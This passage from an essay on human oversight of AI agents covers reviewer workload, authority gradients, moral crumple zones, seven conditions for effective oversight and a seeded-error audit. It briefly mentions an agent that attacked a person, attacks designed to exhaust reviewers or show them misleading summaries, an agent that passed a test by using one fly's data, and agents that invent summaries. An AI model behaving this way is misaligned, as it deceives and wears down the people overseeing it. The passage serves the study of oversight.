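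Experts struggle with volume too. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave computer scientists and psychologists 20 minutes to check an AI's grades for 82 student answers, less than 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. Abulibdeh and colleagues (2026) argue in *Who's really in the loop?* that clinicians work under constraints that prevent them from properly questioning an algorithm's output.

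Status and workload are not really rival explanations, because they mainly act on different steps and the steps multiply. Suppose a reviewer notices 80% of errors under a light load and 30% under a heavy one. Suppose also that a secure reviewer objects to 90% of the errors she notices and an insecure one to 40%. Their catch rates, if every objection succeeds, would be:

| | Secure reviewer | Insecure reviewer |
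|---|---|---|
| Light load | 72% | 32% |
| Heavy load | 27% | 12% |

With these invented values, protecting the reviewer adds 40 percentage points under a light load but only 15 under a heavy one. An employer who protects an overloaded reviewer may see little improvement and wrongly conclude that protection doesn't work.

Low status can also cause the overload. Managers will probably listen if a senior doctor complains that a queue is too long, but the accounts clerk's supervisor counts how many requests she clears in a day. Comparing junior and senior reviewers in real workplaces would therefore mix the effects of status and overload. Separating them would take a trial that randomly varied both the number of requests reviewers saw and the consequences they faced for rejecting a good one.

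For AI agents, employers should probably deal with load and visibility first. Anthropic's testers could reject any command without annoying a boss, and they still missed 86% of the dangerous ones. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) uses a mathematical model of a tiring reviewer to argue that sending people more requests can make a system less safe. For a rough calculation based on the testers' results, suppose an agent takes 500 actions, including ten dangerous ones spread evenly. If a reviewer blocks 17% of the dangerous actions in her first 50 requests and 5% after that, she will stop 0.6 of the ten on average. If a filter instead sends her only 50 actions, including eight of the dangerous ones, she will stop about 1.4. That is more than twice as many, but she still approves most of the dangerous actions she sees. The calculation assumes that the testers' catch rate fell because they got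 tired, which Anthropic's trial didn't establish.

### From captains and doctors to AI agents

An AI agent has no rank, so it can't fail a trainee or cancel a temp's next shift, but the employer who bought it can. When the nurse Adam Hart refused to act on a sepsis alert, he had to defy the charge nurse and the hospital's protocol. Psychologists call the perceived difference in power between two people an authority gradient. Research on authority gradients applies to AI agents to the extent that reviewers believe a manager wants the agent's work approved. This is an inference, because none of the experiments in the table had a junior employee review an agent's work for a manager who was impatient for the result.

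Reviewers of agents often have less usable information than junior colleagues do. United 173's flight engineer could read the fuel gauge and hear what was worrying the captain. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes five cooperating agents that exchanged 90 messages, totalling 7,230 words, to work out which two US presidents' birthplaces are farthest apart. Reading the messages would take about half an hour, and the output was the names of two cities. A captain also makes few enough decisions for a colleague to follow, whereas an agent may finish its task before a reviewer works out why an early step looked odd.

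Attackers can also exploit the volume of work reviewers face. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), researchers at Google DeepMind expect attacks designed to wear reviewers out or to show them harmless-looking summaries. Nurses checking doctors' orders are in a different position, because a doctor who gives a wrong order is rarely trying to exhaust the nurse.

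First officers also fly the aircraft and nurses also give drugs, so both keep practising the skills they need to spot errors. People who mostly approve an agent's work may lose those skills. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that if developers train agents on tired users' approvals, the next version could be harder to check, though they don't report a case of this.

Some differences help the reviewer. She can usually reject an agent's work repeatedly without provoking retaliation, although the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh shows she can't rely on this. Managers can keep a log of everything the agent did, and testers can show the same mistake to many reviewers, which airlines can do only in a simulator.

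### What human review is for

Green surveyed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that most rely on abilities people have not shown. He also argues that the promise of a human check persuades governments to adopt algorithms they would otherwise reject. In a 2016 case, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score in sentencing as long as it didn't determine the sentence. The court upheld the defendant's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that a score is useless if it isn't allowed to change any sentence.

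Green would require an agency to justify an algorithm in writing before using it, with evidence that any proposed human oversight works, and then to win public approval. Officials and the public could rubber-stamp that document too, but they would have time to consider one decision, while reviewers make thousands in a hurry. Green's evidence is a strong argument against trusting an untested reviewer but a weaker one against reviewers in general, since he also cites the child-welfare staff who overrode many of a faulty tool's errors. His deeper objection is that even perfect reviewers can't justify an unjust system, which would remain true however many errors they caught.

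In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) examines who takes the blame when a human safeguard fails. A moral crumple zone is a person who is blamed for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. During the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, no instrument showed the operators how much cooling water was in a crucial tank. They inferred the level from another tank, which stayed full, and switched off pumps that the reactor needed. Newspapers blamed human error. Elish accepts that the operators made mistakes, but argues that the control room's designers and the plant's cost-cutting managers had shaped those mistakes.

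Blame raises M, the reviewer's personal loss from a missed error, but it can't help an operator who lacks the necessary instrument. If the blame lands on the operator, the employer also loses less from the accident and has less reason to install the instrument. Blame may not make reviewers feel responsible either. In *Don't blame me* (2026), an experiment on overseeing drones, people without a meaningful choice felt they knew less and had less to do with causing a crash than people who had one.

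Mitchell and colleagues put much of the blame on the design of agents, which they say wears down the attention and skill that oversight requires. They answer the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines, by arguing that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that a person has to authorise as they happen. This difference is a good reason to doubt the comparison. Their evidence that approving an agent's work causes a lasting loss of skill is weaker, because much of it comes from users' own reports and from studies of other tasks, such as writing essays with AI.

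Passi and Singh want to divide responsibility between the builders of agents and the organisations that deploy them. Builders would make it possible to inspect and control an agent's work, and deployers would give reviewers time, training and authority. Shared responsibility can leave each party blaming the other. As a partial answer, they say an organisation should specify in advance who can halt an agent, revoke its access or require it to rerun a task.

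Others would hand routine checks to machines. The Singapore Consensus reports that Microsoft favours sending people only the actions that are uncertain or could do more harm. BMJ's *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) notes that AI alone can outperform people using the same AI on complex medical reasoning, though such tests cover only part of a doctor's work. For coding agents, the main evidence for this approach is the trial of Anthropic's classifier. In a separate test by Apollo Research, a safety company, improvements to the classifier cut the share of artificial attacks it missed from 12% to 7%.

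Green's worry about legitimacy applies to automated checks too, because a trusted classifier encourages people to let agents do more. In Anthropic's trial, the testers missed 86% of dangerous commands and the classifier missed 11%. If those rates held in real use, agents would have to attempt about eight times as many dangerous actions for the classifier to miss as many as the testers would. That is a large margin for commands like those in the trial, but it would be smaller for actions whose danger depends on something only the user knows.

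### Seven conditions

Two published lists of conditions are a useful starting point. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* requires a reviewer to have causal power (she can change the outcome), epistemic access (she knows enough about the situation), self-control (she is alert and in charge of her own actions) and fitting intentions (she wants to reduce the risk). Van de Sande, Economou-Zavlanos and van Genderen (2026) wrote their list for hospitals. Their conditions, according to Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop*, are knowledge of the system, time to assess its output, authority to challenge it and the practical ability to intervene.

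Both lists require knowledge and the power to act. The hospital list makes time a separate condition, while the other treats time pressure as a threat to its four conditions. Only the first list requires the reviewer to want to do the job well. Neither list requires anyone to measure whether she catches errors, or anyone else to respond when she objects, although the captain's response on United 173 and the cardiologist's over dofetilide mattered as much as the warnings. The cases support a longer list, though they support some conditions better than others.

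| Condition | Support | Main cost | Sign that it is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence independent of the agent's own account | Good: sources helped raters, while adding an AI's verdict led them to repeat its mistakes | Building the display, and more to read | Reviewers approve a false summary when the records contradict it |
| Enough expertise, or someone to ask | Good for expertise, mixed for colleagues | Specialists' pay, and delay | Reviewers can't explain an error even after someone points to it |
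| Authority to stop the action | Indirect: it was one part of successful catheter programmes | Needless delays | A test action runs after a reviewer rejects it |
| Protection for wrong but reasonable stops | One trial of a surgeon's manner, plus interviews | More false alarms | Reviewers reject more errors when their names are hidden |
| A duty on seniors to respond | Accident recordings and individual cases, but no trial | Seniors' time | Test objections go unanswered |
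| A bearable load | Testers' falling catch rate and modelling | More staff, or fewer reviews | Reviewers decide faster than anyone could read |
| Measurement with seeded errors | Strong in logic, because logs omit the errors that everyone missed | Staff time and trust | The employer can't state a catch rate |

An example from Passi and Singh shows why a correct-looking result is not enough evidence that an agent did the work properly. Biologists asked an agent to compare how fast a group of fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The agent used one fly's data for the whole group. That fly happened to be close to the average, so the answer passed the automatic test, and the team discovered the shortcut only by examining how the agent had worked. The agent's own explanation is a poor substitute for that examination because it can be incomplete or wrong.

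Reading every log is not a practical alternative. A researcher in the same laboratory checked another analysis by plotting the positions of a fly's left and right legs, which should alternate as it walks. If the two lines rise and fall together, something has gone wrong. An expert has to choose a check like this, but a junior reviewer can then use it, as nurses used the catheter checklist. It will miss errors the expert didn't foresee. For example, the agent's labels can be off by one video frame while the graph still looks right. Kasneci and Kasneci would therefore require independent verification for high-risk actions and let low-risk ones run automatically.

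Protection for mistaken stops needs a limit. A stop is reasonable if the evidence available at the time gave grounds for doubt, whatever turned out later. If a needless stop had no consequences for the clerk, F would be zero and so would her threshold, F / (F + M). She would have reason to reject anything she had the slightest doubt about. The charity wants a stop whenever the chance of an error is above 1%, and she would share that threshold if a missed error were 99 times as bad for her as a needless stop. No employer can set these consequences so precisely, but the calculation suggests keeping a small burden on needless stops, such as writing one line about the reason. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* warns that having to file a report can deter people from overriding a system, so the line should be short.

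Seniors can respond well to an objection without agreeing with it. A deadline makes the duty to respond easier to enforce if the action stays on hold until someone replies. If five reviewers each raise four objections a day and each objection takes five minutes to answer, a senior will spend an hour and 40 minutes a day answering them. Many objections will probably be about the same fault. Gaube and colleagues describe a separate layer of oversight for repeated faults, in which developers watch for patterns across many cases and repair the system.

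### A seeded-error audit

Suppose the housing charity puts 40 faulty merge requests among the clerk's ordinary work, each pairing two different firms, and a colleague blocks any she approves. She rejects five. Her catch rate is 12.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 5% to 26%. Even at the top of that range, she would miss nearly three errors in four, so the charity has learned that its check is weak. But if she caught eight of 40 after training, the charity couldn't tell whether the training had worked or she had been lucky.

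Narrowing the interval to about five percentage points either side would take roughly 170 seeded errors. If one request in 50 contains a seeded error and the clerk handles 40 requests a day, 40 errors will take ten weeks and 170 will take most of a working year. Testers could plant errors more often, but that might make her more alert than usual. The charity could get an answer sooner by testing several clerks, but the result would describe the group rather than her.

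The charity should also check how often she rejects sound requests. If she rejected 12.5% of those too, she would be doing no better than someone who rejected one request in eight at random.

Screen records and a short interview can help find the step at which she fails:

| Step | Seeded errors | Share of the step before |
|---|---|---|
| Placed in her queue | 40 | |
| She opened both records | 12 | 30% |
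| She noticed the different bank details | 9 | 75% |
| She rejected the request | 5 | 56% |

Most of the errors she misses get past her before she has seen any evidence. If the request displayed both sets of bank details, and she noticed and rejected errors at the same rates as now, she would catch about 17 of the 40. If the charity instead protected her well enough that she rejected every error she noticed, she would catch nine, so it should change the screen first. The figure for noticing is the least reliable because, as with Hofling's nurses, it depends on what she says afterwards.

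Testers could also let some of her objections reach a supervisor who doesn't know the errors are deliberate, and record whether the supervisor acts, asks a question or tells her to get on with it.

Mitchell and colleagues, who call seeded errors "canaries", warn that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance and that managers could use the results to judge performance. A clerk who fears punishment for a miss may learn to recognise the testers' errors without getting better at finding real ones. Mitchell and colleagues suggest responding to a miss with a break, a change of task or more training. The charity could also give managers only team results, although a team of one or two clerks would offer little anonymity.

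The charity can test the agent in a similar way. Mitchell and colleagues suggest giving an agent a task it can't complete, such as summarising a file that testers have deleted, to see whether it reports the problem. If the agent invents a summary, the charity should stop showing the clerk the agent's account of its work as evidence that a merger is safe.
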